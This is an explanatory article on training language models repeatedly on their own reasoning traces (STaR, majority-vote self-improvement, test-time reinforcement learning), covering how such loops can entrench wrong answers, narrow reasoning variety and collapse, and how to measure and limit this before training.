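# Training a language model repeatedly on its own reasoning: how the loop can entrench the model's biases, and how to detect and limit this

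## How a model is trained on its own reasoning

A language model continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When it works on a mathematics problem, it usually writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. These steps are called a reasoning trace, though papers from 2022 mostly say "rationale". Models that write good traces solve more problems. Developers need examples to teach a model to write good traces, but having people write worked solutions takes time and money. Since 2022, researchers have also had the model write traces itself, used a rule to select some of them, and trained the model on the selection.

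Several rounds of this make up a self-training loop. Such loops have greatly raised accuracy in published experiments, but they also train the model on its own habits, some of which are errors. This can cause entrenchment, where a preference of the starting model (the model before the first round) grows stronger or harder to reverse because the model keeps training on its own outputs.

The training takes one of two forms. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a chosen set of texts. Each step adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour, to make those texts more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several outputs, and a rule gives each one a numerical score called the reward. The update then makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

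A widely used version for reasoning is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. The model answers one problem many times, and the update weights each trace by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 8 of 32 traces earn a reward of 1 and the other 24 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each rewarded trace gets a weight of about +1.73 and each other trace about −0.58. If all 32 earn the same reward, each reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

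### Write, filter, train, repeat

Nearly every loop of this kind has the same four steps.

1. **Write.** The current model (the generating model) answers a large set of problems, often several times each, with a trace every time.
2. **Filter.** A rule decides which traces to keep, or what reward each one earns.
3. **Train.** Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning makes the selected traces more probable.
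4. **Repeat.** The newly trained model writes the next batch. One pass through writing, filtering and training is a round.

A round of fine-tuning can cover a whole dataset and take thousands of training steps, while a round of reinforcement learning may cover one small batch of problems and take a single step.

Most of what a model learns in the loop comes from the filter. A model that trains on a fair sample of its own outputs, with nothing removed, learns nothing from them on average, because the sample contains each kind of trace in the proportion in which the model already writes it. In symbols, the average of ∇ log p over a model's own outputs is zero, since the probabilities always add up to 1. Similarly, Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) note in the survey *Self-Training* that a classifier that labels all its unlabelled data at once and retrains on those labels performs just as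 it did before. However, the proportions in a finite sample vary by chance, so the model can still drift. Many loops also sample at a low temperature, a setting that makes the model choose its most likely words more often, and this is already a kind of selection that reinforces the model's existing tendencies.

### STaR

The prototype for these loops is the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *STaR*. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and datasets of questions and correct final answers without reasoning traces. One dataset was CommonsenseQA, which has 9,741 multiple-choice training questions with five options each.

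For CommonsenseQA, people supplied only ten example questions with reasoning traces, adapted from earlier work. Zelikman and colleagues placed these ten before every training question, and GPT-J imitated them. When asked what can be used to carry a small dog, the model reasoned that the answer must be something that can carry a small dog, that baskets hold things, and that the answer is therefore "basket". A filter kept each trace whose final answer matched the answer key, without checking the steps. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the kept traces, had it attempt all the questions again, and repeated the process until accuracy stopped rising.

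To avoid overfitting, the researchers started each round's training from the original GPT-J rather than from the previous round's model. Only text therefore passes from one round to the next. The improved model writes better traces, and a fresh copy of the original GPT-J is then trained on them.

This version of the loop stalls because the model never trains on problems it can't solve. To address this, Zelikman and colleagues added a second attempt, which they called rationalization. For each question the model got wrong, they put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint and had the model write a justification for it. If the justification ended in the correct answer, they removed the hint and added the example to the training set, so the training text reads as though the model had found the answer unaided.

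Rationalization adds traces that the model did not produce when it reasoned without a hint, and their quality is uneven. One question in the paper's random sample of justifications from the untrained GPT-J is about where an American town's courthouse is likely to be. The model wrote that a courthouse has a location and that the capital city is the location of a state's capital, then answered "center of town", which was the hint. Zelikman and colleagues wrote that some of these arguments resembled "template-matching more than reasoning", but judged the sample overall to be about as good as the traces the same model wrote without hints.

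STaR used fine-tuning, but its filter is very close to a reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the direction that most increases the expected reward is the average of

1(answer correct) × ∇ log p(trace, answer | question)

over the model's own outputs. The first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so those traces vanish from the sum, just as they vanish from STaR's training set. STaR departs from true reinforcement learning in two ways, as Zelikman and colleagues point out. It takes only the model's single most likely output for each question, which they say may bias the search for traces, and it takes many training steps on the same batch.

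The main results, as percentages of questions answered correctly, were these. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems in words.

| GPT-J with… | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| example traces in the prompt, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| fine-tuning on final answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, the loop made a small model perform about as well as a version of GPT-3 about thirty times its size, which scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on answers. By the end, 86.7% of the training questions had contributed a trace, about a tenth of them through rationalization. In whole-number addition, rationalization made early progress much faster, with accuracy on two-digit sums rising from under 1% to 32% in one round. After 16 rounds, the model got 89.5% of sums of up to five digits right, compared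 with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without traces. On GSM8K, rationalization made almost no difference.

Some evidence suggests that the traces improved as well as the answers. Twenty crowdworkers compared traces for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after the loop, and they were 30% more likely to rank the later trace higher. The study was small, and the workers judged which trace best justified the answer, not whether it reflected how the model had reached it. The loop also requires a model that can already solve enough problems to train on. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, solved too few in the first round to start the loop, even on arithmetic.

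These accuracies have since been surpassed. By the end of 2022, a much larger model trained on its own reasoning traces, without an answer key, had scored above 80% on GSM8K.

### Loops without an answer key

Zelikman and colleagues had also tried to train without an answer key. They let the model answer each question several times and treated the most frequent answer as correct. The result was much worse than with real answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) had introduced this voting method to get better answers from a model without any training. It also suggested that the method could produce data for fine-tuning.

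Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) carried out that suggestion in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They started with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, ninety times as many as GPT-J. The model wrote 32 traces for each training question. The most frequent final answer, called the majority vote, became the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct although nobody has checked it. The researchers added all traces that reached this answer to the training set and discarded the rest.

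In one of their examples, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four main courses at $20 each, then tips 20%. One trace multiplies the $90 bill by 1.2, and another adds an $18 tip to the bill. Both reach $108. A third trace leaves out the appetizer and reaches $96, which loses the vote two to one.

After a single round of fine-tuning, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 73.5% with one trace per problem, and from 74.4% to 82.1% with a vote over its answers at test time. When Huang and colleagues trained only on the winning answers, without the traces, accuracy with one trace per problem rose by about 5 points instead of 17. Voting probably worked here and not in STaR because PaLM was a stronger starting model. STaR started from GPT-J, which solved only about 3% of GSM8K when given example traces, and a vote is unlikely to select a correct answer when nearly all the answers are wrong.

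*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which uses the vote to set the reward. It is called "test-time" because the model trains on the test problems themselves, without their answers. The model writes 64 traces for each problem, the most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, and 32 of the traces are used for training. A trace earns 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. GRPO then updates the weights. When the problem comes up again, the updated model writes new traces, and a new vote sets the pseudo-label.

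This reward is label-free, meaning it depends only on the model's own outputs. If 8 of the 32 training traces agree with the vote, each of those 8 gets a weight of +1.73 in the update, whether their shared answer is right or wrong.

The training still worked well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard American school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. AIME results varied a lot between models. LLaMA-3.1-8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0%, while Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero.

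These scores are from the same problems the model had practised on, which would normally be a reason to discount them. But Zuo and colleagues also found that training on one benchmark improved accuracy on the others, so the model had learned something more general than a list of answers. It also did more than learn to reproduce its original vote. In one run on AMC, another competition set, the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's single answers ended more than 20 points above that of the starting model's vote.

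Part of the explanation is that many rewards are correct even when the vote is wrong. On AIME, the first votes were right for only 37% of problems, but 92% of individual rewards were right. The model's wrong answers were scattered, so most of them didn't match even a wrong pseudo-label and were correctly marked wrong. Runs with a poor choice of temperature or batch size never settled, and gains were smaller on harder problems, which the researchers attributed to the model's lack of prior knowledge.

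Many methods now build on TTRL. *TTVS* (2026), for example, uses the same vote and 0-or-1 reward. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) lists variants that soften the pseudo-label, penalise low-confidence answers or restrict which tokens an update can affect, and warns that voting can amplify noise when agreement is weak. Some runs also collapse, sharply losing accuracy or variety. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still described the field as lacking a formal account of when such labels can be trusted.

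### An older idea with a known weakness

Machines learned from their own decisions long before language models existed. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a detector that used its own output in place of a teacher, and showed that it never converges to the best possible detector but in practice does almost as well. Yarowsky (1995) applied the idea to text in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*. To separate "plant" the organism from "plant" the factory, the program started with two seed words, "life" and "manufacturing", which labelled about 2% of 7,538 examples. It learned more clues from those examples, labelled others it was now confident about, and repeated the process. Across twelve ambiguous words, the method averaged over 96% accuracy. The program corrected most of its early mistakes because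 it dropped an example from the training set when the example's score fell below a threshold. But Yarowsky also saw that some strong clues "may become entrenched as indicators for the wrong class", and countered this by widening the context the program looked at and varying the threshold at random. Later work on image classifiers named the problem confirmation bias. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) describes how training on wrong predictions raises a network's confidence in them and makes the model resist change. The problem can be reduced: in one of the paper's tests, blending pairs of training images and their labels cut the error from 11.4% to 7.2%.

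### Three things that go by the name of bias

Confirmation bias in an image classifier involves only labels. The network mislabels a picture and becomes more confident in the wrong label. A reasoning trace contains more than a label, and writers on self-training loops use "bias" to mean at least three different things. A loop can have one of these biases without the others.

**Wrong answers that the model favours.** Suppose most of PaLM's traces on the restaurant problem had left out the appetizer. Then $96 would have won the vote, and the traces with the correct answer would have been discarded. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this failure in TTRL, where a popular wrong answer earns the reward and its share of the vote grows each round.

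Checking answers against a key prevents training from reinforcing the model's biases only to the extent that the key is sound. Zelikman and colleagues warn that STaR will amplify a prejudice if it is "useful" for matching a dataset's answers, and that rationalization adds to the problem by eliciting biased answers the model might not have reached unprompted. The bias may not be visible in the reasoning traces, they add, because a model could settle on a biased answer at once and then write an innocent justification. The few examples they examined on gender looked encouraging, but they called for a much fuller study.

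Repeated training on its own reasoning can narrow the range of methods a model uses. The two correct traces on the restaurant problem used different methods. If after some rounds the model only multiplies by 1.2, it still gets that problem right, and its ordinary accuracy doesn't fall. The loss appears on other problems, where only the abandoned method worked. Detecting it requires drawing many samples per problem and checking whether any of them is correct, a measure called pass@k, where k is the number of samples.

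Huang and colleagues found that the best temperature for sampling from PaLM rose from 0.7 to 1.2 after a single round, and they thought this was because training had made the model's outputs less varied. Voting can reduce variety in another way. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that voting discards every trace outside the majority, whatever its quality, and on hard problems the discarded traces may include the correct ones.

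**Style or form specific to the generating model.** STaR's traces on CommonsenseQA often begin with "The answer must be", and their structure is close to that of the ten examples in the prompt. When Zelikman and colleagues left the examples out of later rounds, the traces drifted further and further from that form. Keeping the examples limited the drift. To prevent a related problem, overfitting to one kind of prompt or answer, Huang and colleagues rewrote every kept trace in four formats, with and without worked steps and with and without examples in front.

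Training can greatly change the form of a model's reasoning even when the filter doesn't select for form directly. When Zuo and colleagues ran TTRL on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, the average response of a 1.5-billion-parameter model shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, while accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%. The reward contained no term for length. However, responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, and a response cut off before it states an answer cannot match the majority vote, which may account for some of the change. The shorter responses were preferable in this case because they were also more accurate.

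## Measuring the starting model's errors before training

Training a model on its own reasoning mostly strengthens the answers it already favours, so the starting model's errors are a good guide to what the loop will reinforce. He, Zuo and colleagues tested this in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) by training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 problems from MATH-500. Each run made 100 passes over its problem, with a label-free reward for confident text. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident in its most likely answer without changing whether that answer was correct. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

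On whole benchmarks, the outcome depends heavily on the starting model. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, ran TTRL on three models and compared their accuracy on each problem before and after training. Before training, the models reliably solved 44.5% of the problems. Training taught them to solve another 0.7%, but their accuracy fell on 21.6%. On MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of the problems for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but on only 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which had reliably solved 74.4% of the problems before training. The Llama model's average accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so the declines on individual problems were not visible in the average.

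### What to record for each problem

The basic measurement is to have the starting model answer each problem many times, say 32, with the same prompt, temperature and length limit that the loop will use. After grouping equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, one records:

- the most frequent answer and its share of the samples;
- the share of the second most frequent answer;
- the number of samples without a readable final answer;
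- for problems with a known answer, whether the most frequent answer is correct and whether any sample is.

Unreadable answers should be counted separately because they can make a model look worse at reasoning than it is. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 33% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses to 370 MATH-500 problems had no readable answer before training. After 90 TTRL updates, the figure was under 2%. Some of the early improvement in such a loop therefore comes from the model learning to state its answer in a readable form.

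### Using a small labelled sample

Only the last item on the list requires an answer key, and a small labelled sample is enough for a rough estimate. The false-majority share is the fraction of problems whose most frequent answer is wrong, which equals 1 minus majority accuracy.

Shen and colleagues give an example of a problem on which majority accuracy and pass@32 disagree. Of 32 responses, 18 share a wrong answer, 10 give the right one and 4 give other wrong answers. The majority is false, but the problem counts as a success for pass@32 because at least one sample is right. The gap between pass@32 and majority accuracy is the fraction of problems like this one, where the model found the right answer and the vote missed it. This splits the false-majority share into two parts:

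false-majority share = (pass@32 − majority accuracy) + (1 − pass@32)

A better way of choosing among the model's answers could shrink the first part. The second part consists of problems on which all 32 samples are wrong, so choosing among them differently would not help.

Suppose someone looks up the correct answers to 50 problems and sorts the problems by the share of the model's answers that match its most frequent one. The numbers are invented.

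| Share of the most frequent answer | Problems | Majority wrong | Majority wrong, but a correct sample exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 14 | 5 | 4 |
| under 50% | 16 | 13 | 7 |
| **All** | **50** | **20** | **12** |

The false-majority share is 20/50, or 40%, and majority accuracy is 60%. Pass@32 is (30 + 12)/50, or 84%, which is 24 points above majority accuracy. The rows matter as much as the totals because they show how far to trust a vote of a given size on problems without an answer key. Here, a large majority is wrong about one time in ten, and a small majority is wrong about four times in five.

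With only fifty problems, the 40% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the true share could easily be anywhere between 26% and 54%. He and colleagues also point out that guessing alone pushes pass@k towards 100% on multiple-choice questions. With five options, 32 random guesses include the right one 99.9% of the time, so the gap means little on such questions.

### How often the majority is wrong

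*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* measures the false-majority share on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024, listed from easiest to hardest, and reports that it "rises sharply with difficulty". Zuo and colleagues report that the first votes were right on 37% of AIME problems, which corresponds to a false-majority share of 63%.

Ordinary accuracy can miss this pattern. In the tool-verification experiments, difficulty seemed to matter little to the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which answered 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems correctly, 36.3% at the middle level and 22.3% at the hardest. After TTRL, which trained the model on its own votes, it scored 95.0% on the easiest level and 47.0% on the hardest, so its starting accuracy was a poor guide to where the training would work.

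Shen and colleagues report how often the vote misses a correct answer that the model has produced. Most of their measurements come from models already trained with TTRL, but for one model they also give figures from before training.

| Model and problems | Stage | Pass@32 | Majority@32 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC 2023 | before training | 90.0% | 67.5% | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC 2023 | after TTRL | 77.5% | 65.0% | 12.5 |
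| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | after TTRL | 46.7% | 26.7% | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, AMC 2023 | after TTRL | 92.5% | 82.5% | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-L5 | after TTRL | 92.5% | 84.8% | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | after TTRL | 93.0% | 83.2% | 9.7 |

The first two rows are a good reason to measure before training. The gap on AMC nearly halved because the model no longer produced any correct answer to some problems it had sometimes solved before. Majority accuracy fell slightly, so the smaller gap did not reflect a better vote. Single-answer accuracy rose from 46% to 56% in the same run. The set has only 40 problems, so the drop in pass@32 amounts to five problems. Still, when the researchers trained the same starting model with true answers, pass@32 ended at 92.5%, so reinforcement learning does not have to cause this loss.

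### Narrow votes and misleading agreement

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two reasons a vote can be wrong. The model's most probable answer may itself be wrong, or it may be right but lose a particular vote by chance. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 55% of the time. A vote among 9 samples still picks the wrong answer about 38% of the time, and a vote among 33 about 28%. More samples help in this case, but if the model gives the right answer only 45% of the time, they make the vote wrong more often.

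Close votes are common on the problems a model could learn most from. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) examines about 9,200 problems on which Qwen3-4B was unsure. On average, 54% of the eight attempts at a problem gave the most frequent answer, and these problems accounted for most of the voting failures. *RESTRAIN* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Qwen3-4B-Base, though at the end of training. Small majorities were often wrong, and when the majority was very small, often none of the 32 samples was correct.

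Strong agreement can mislead too, especially if the model systematically struggles with one kind of problem. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, on its own majority answers to questions about charts. Its accuracy on two kinds of chart left out of the training fell in all five runs, by 8.4 to 18.8 points. On kinds of chart where the starting model's majority answer was already wrong, notably scatter plots, training made the model repeat the wrong answer more consistently, although the size of this effect varied. The false-majority share is therefore worth computing for each type of problem as well as overall.

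### A short trial run

Sampling shows what the model does now, but not how it will respond to training. He et al. propose testing this with a trial run. They train the model with the majority-vote reward and record the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%, which they call the Model Collapse Step. Reward accuracy is the share of traces whose majority-vote reward matches the reward the true answer would have given.

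This 1% threshold is very low. In the example with 18, 10 and 4 responses, the majority answer is wrong, so the vote wrongly rewards 18 traces and wrongly denies a reward to 10. It correctly gives 0 to the last 4, which makes reward accuracy 12.5%. To get below 1%, the model must give the same wrong answer in nearly every trace on nearly every problem. The Model Collapse Step therefore comes when the collapse is almost complete, and an early warning requires a higher threshold.

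He and colleagues tested the measure on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, which collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. They also trained each model in the ordinary way, with true answers, for one pass through DAPO-17k (about 17,000 mathematics problems) and measured the improvement on AIME 2024. Models that collapsed later gained more from this labelled training. He and colleagues describe the correlation as strong and found that the collapse step predicted the gain at least as well as the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did. But they tested only seven models, and the collapse steps fall into two clusters, one below 25 and one above 110. Much of the correlation could come from the difference between these clusters. If so, the measure would separate weak candidates from strong ones but would not reliably rank the strong ones.

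The trial run is appealing because it uses fewer tokens than labelled training. Labelled training of all seven models takes 7 models × 17,000 problems × 8 traces × 7,000 tokens, or about 6.66 billion tokens. The trial runs lasted 662 steps in total, which at 32 problems per step comes to 1.19 billion tokens, a 5.6-fold reduction. However, the paper's default settings list 64 problems per step, which would make the reduction 2.8-fold. The reduction also depends on how soon a model fails. At 32 problems per step, the model that collapsed after 14 steps had used 448 problems, and the one that lasted 195 steps had used 6,240.

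By its own definition, the measure requires true answers, although He and colleagues state that it doesn't. The training itself needs no answer key, but detecting when reward accuracy has fallen below 1% does, because reward accuracy compares each reward with the true answer. The experiments didn't run into this problem because DAPO-17k comes with answers.

Someone without a full answer key could label a small part of the training set and track reward accuracy on it. They could also watch for the average majority-vote reward approaching 1, which requires no labels. That signal is ambiguous because it shows only that the model's answers are consistent. In one of the paper's runs, on 32 problems, the reward approached 1 while the model's true accuracy stayed high.

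*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) tries to forecast collapse from a network's initial state, without a trial run. In tests on a plain neural network rather than a language model, the forecast separated collapsing runs from stable ones well, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it predicted collapse far less often than collapse occurred, so a favourable forecast would be weak evidence that a run is safe.

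### Differences between model families

He and colleagues also compared two model families in more detail, training four models on DAPO-17k with the majority-vote reward. Two were base models, which had learned only to continue text. The other two had also gone through supervised fine-tuning on example responses before any reinforcement learning.

| Starting model | Earlier training | What happened |
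|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | base model | reward accuracy near zero by about step 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | supervised fine-tuning | reward accuracy above 80% throughout |
| Llama-3.1-8B | base model | failed by step 40 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | supervised fine-tuning | improved at first, then collapsed later than the base model |

The researchers conclude that Qwen models are fundamentally more stable, but their comparison can't establish this because the Llama models were also about five times as large. Size affected stability in the same paper. Qwen3-4B collapsed well before Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8-billion-parameter model from the Llama family collapsed about 40 steps before a 3-billion-parameter one.

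The evidence that earlier fine-tuning delays collapse is better, since it appears within both families, but the kind of fine-tuning matters. In a wider comparison of 11 models, Qwen models with mathematical training or supervised fine-tuning on reasoning stayed stable. The Qwen model tuned to follow general instructions reached complete agreement with itself by step 180, as the base model did. All the Llama models eventually collapsed, though the instruction-tuned version lasted longest. Testing the exact version that will enter the loop is safest, because results for a related model may not carry over.

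Varied output doesn't guarantee stability either. In both families, the base models started with more varied word choices than their fine-tuned versions but had lower reward accuracy and collapsed sooner.

### Reading the measurements

Here are four invented problems, each with 32 samples.

| Problem | Right answer | Most common wrong answer | Other answers | Largest share | Suggested action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
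| A: confidently right | 29 | 1 | 2 | 91% | keep |
| B: narrowly right | 13 | 11 | 8 | 41% | give no label yet |
| C: narrowly wrong | 11 | 13 | 8 | 41% | give no label; check the answer by other means |
| D: confidently wrong | 1 | 29 | 2 | 91% | leave out until someone supplies the answer |

Without an answer key, A is indistinguishable from D, and B from C. The labelled sample doesn't identify which unlabelled problems are of which kind, but it shows how common each kind is. If one in ten large majorities in the sample is wrong, about one in ten unlabelled problems that look like A will be like D. The rate may be much higher for some types of problem, and whether it is acceptable depends on the use.

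**Problem A** is safe to train on, but the model has little left to learn from it.

**Problems B and C** are too close to call. The leading answer is two votes ahead, but chance alone typically shifts the difference by about five. Telling a true lead of this size from a tie would take roughly 760 samples, so withholding the label usually takes less compute. *What If Consensus Lies?* proposes accepting an answer as a positive pseudo-label only if its share of the votes and its lead over the second answer are both large enough. Caution is especially useful here because GRPO gives each rewarded trace more weight when fewer traces earn the reward. Each of the 13 winning traces in C would get a weight of about +1.21, compared with +0.32 for each of the 29 in D. Lin and colleagues also found that intervening helps most on problems of medium difficulty, where the starting model is right 30% to 70%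 of the time. If a calculation or a separate verifier can check the answers, C is a good problem to use it on, since a third of the samples are already correct.

More samples or a stricter voting threshold will not fix **Problem D**. Leaving it out avoids rewarding the wrong answer, and other problems of the same type are worth checking. Including a few such problems by mistake does not necessarily ruin a run. When He and colleagues trained a model separately on six problems for which the reward mostly favoured wrong traces, its answers to two other problems still changed from wrong to right. If someone supplies the correct answer to D, the loop can train on the one correct sample.

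## Keeping traces that reach a known answer

A filter that checks final answers against an answer key, as STaR's does, can deal with problem D and takes almost no compute when answers are short. But a trace that passes may be a sound solution, a lucky guess or, with STaR's rationalization, a justification the model wrote after seeing the answer. The filter also doesn't balance the number of traces per problem, so easy problems can dominate the training set.

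### Right answers from flawed reasoning

A wrong solution can reach the right answer in several ways. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts examples from a 4-billion-parameter model. In some, the error doesn't change the answer, as when the model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for |x|. In others, an unsound method gives the right number by coincidence. In what the paper calls "miracle steps", the correct result appears without justification after working that doesn't lead to it. The number of such cases found depends on how strict the checker is. The human annotators in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) flagged missing steps and misunderstood concepts, but could overlook small slips that left the answer unchanged.

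Lucky guesses are most common on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model can work out 60 of 100 five-option questions and guesses on the other 40. With one attempt each, about 8 guesses will be right, so 8 of the 68 kept traces, or 12%, end in a lucky guess. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found a related pattern in several models, whose faulty steps fed into the final answer less often on GPQA, which is multiple-choice, than on AIME, where the model must produce a number.

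In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured the problem using synthetic school mathematics, in which a program can check every step. They trained a small model only on valid solutions with up to 15 operations, then tested it on problems within that limit and on longer ones.

| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
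| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) |

On the longest problems, just over half of the invalid traces had no errors of form or arithmetic. They failed only when the program compared the steps with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. Most of the rest were so malformed that the program could not read them, so a simple format check would have caught them. The model had 124 million parameters and was not in a self-training loop, so these proportions may not carry over to larger models or to self-training.

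It makes sense that the flawed share of kept traces rises with difficulty. If a model solves an easy problem with sound reasoning in 90% of attempts and reaches the answer by luck in another 1%, about 1% of the kept traces are flawed. If it solves a hard problem soundly in 2% of attempts and by luck in another 1%, a third of the kept traces are flawed.

How much harm these traces do is less clear. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, inserted errors into GSM8K's worked solutions and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on them. The model solved 43.6% of test problems within two attempts when none of the solutions were corrupted, and 13.8%, averaged over all kinds of corruption, when all of them were. Correct traces with wrong answers did the most damage, and wrong traces with right answers, which are the kind an answer filter lets through,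 did the least.

Misra and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning with true answers. This brought every version of the model to within two points of the one that had started from clean solutions, which scored about 60%. The result is encouraging for loops that end with such a stage, but the researchers scored only final answers, so it doesn't show that the model's reasoning became sound.

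Puduppully and colleagues also tested what a model learns from bad traces. They trained a model on problems that each had the correct answer but a trace from an unrelated problem. It correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar length, compared with 88% for a model trained on answers alone. On longer problems, the model with mismatched traces scored about 17%, barely better than always answering zero. Scrambling the words in the first tenth of each trace's sentences had almost no effect on accuracy, so the damage seems to depend on how much useful reasoning remains in the trace.

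### Easy problems supply most of the traces

Suppose a model attempts three problems ten times each, with success rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.02. The expected numbers of kept traces are 9, 3 and 0.2, so about 74% of the training set comes from the easiest problem and less than 2% from the hardest. All ten attempts at the hardest problem fail in 82% of rounds, which leaves no traces of it to train on.

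*DART-Math* (2024) found this skew in a published training set built by sampling solutions to the MATH competition problems and keeping the correct ones. The hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels had the most problems, but more than half of those problems were missing from the training set, and the rest supplied only 10.5% of its solutions.

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of traces per problem. Another is to make more attempts at hard problems. A third is to train on pairs, as in direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a correct trace more probable relative to an incorrect one. A problem that the model always solves then contributes nothing, because it has no incorrect trace to pair. The table compares these options for the three problems above, assuming that each trace appears in at most one pair.

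| Rule | Easy (0.9) | Medium (0.3) | Hard (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep every correct trace | 74% | 25% | 2% |
| keep at most three per problem | 53% | 43% | 4% |
| keep at most one per problem | 46% | 45% | 8% |
| pair each correct trace with an incorrect one | 25% | 71% | 5% |
| sample until each problem should yield three | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The last row is the most even but also requires the most attempts, about 163 instead of 30, and 150 of them go to the hard problem.

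**Capping** takes little effort, but the evidence for it is indirect. *DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) allowed at most five pairs per question but did not test the cap separately. It found that easy questions lost the most variety during a loop. In the easiest of five groups, a measure of variety among correct solutions fell by 43.8%, compared with 19.7% in the hardest. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) cites similar evidence from reinforcement learning, where prompts with high success rates contributed strongly to the loss of variety. Both findings suggest that extra traces from easy problems do some harm as well as taking up space.

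**Extra sampling** can recover many of the missing problems. *DART-Math* reports that with enough attempts, the models it tested found a correct answer to more than 99% of MATH-500 problems. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) divides the sampling into stages of 2, 10 and 100 attempts and focuses each stage on harder problems. A hundred attempts at the problem with a 0.02 success rate have an 87% chance of producing at least one correct answer.

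However, the hardest problems may not be the best use of those attempts. *HS-STaR* (2025) found that very difficult questions contributed much less to training than questions near the limit of the model's ability. Extra attempts also produce more lucky answers. A hundred random guesses at a five-option question produce about 20 traces with the correct answer but no useful reasoning. It is therefore safer to spend extra attempts on problems whose answers are hard to guess, starting with those the model already solves occasionally.

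### Accuracy rises while variety falls

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) examined what else changes when such a loop improves accuracy. They compared three loops on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all much less capable than current models. One loop repeatedly fine-tuned the model on its correct traces, one used DPO, and one alternated between the two. They first trained each model on the dataset's worked solutions. In later rounds, they sampled 50 answers to every problem from the model and checked them against the answer key.

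Accuracy rose in all three loops. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B improved from 61.8% to 68.9% with fine-tuning, 71.0% with DPO and 72.8% with the alternating loop. On the harder MATH dataset, it improved from 11.6% to 17.6% at best. These figures come from each loop's best round. Accuracy usually levelled off after four or five rounds, and sometimes fell slightly.

The loop mainly made the model more likely to give correct answers that it could already sometimes produce. Wu and colleagues selected test problems that a later model got right with its single most likely answer and the first-round model got wrong. Given up to 64 attempts at each problem, the first-round model solved nearly all of them at least once.

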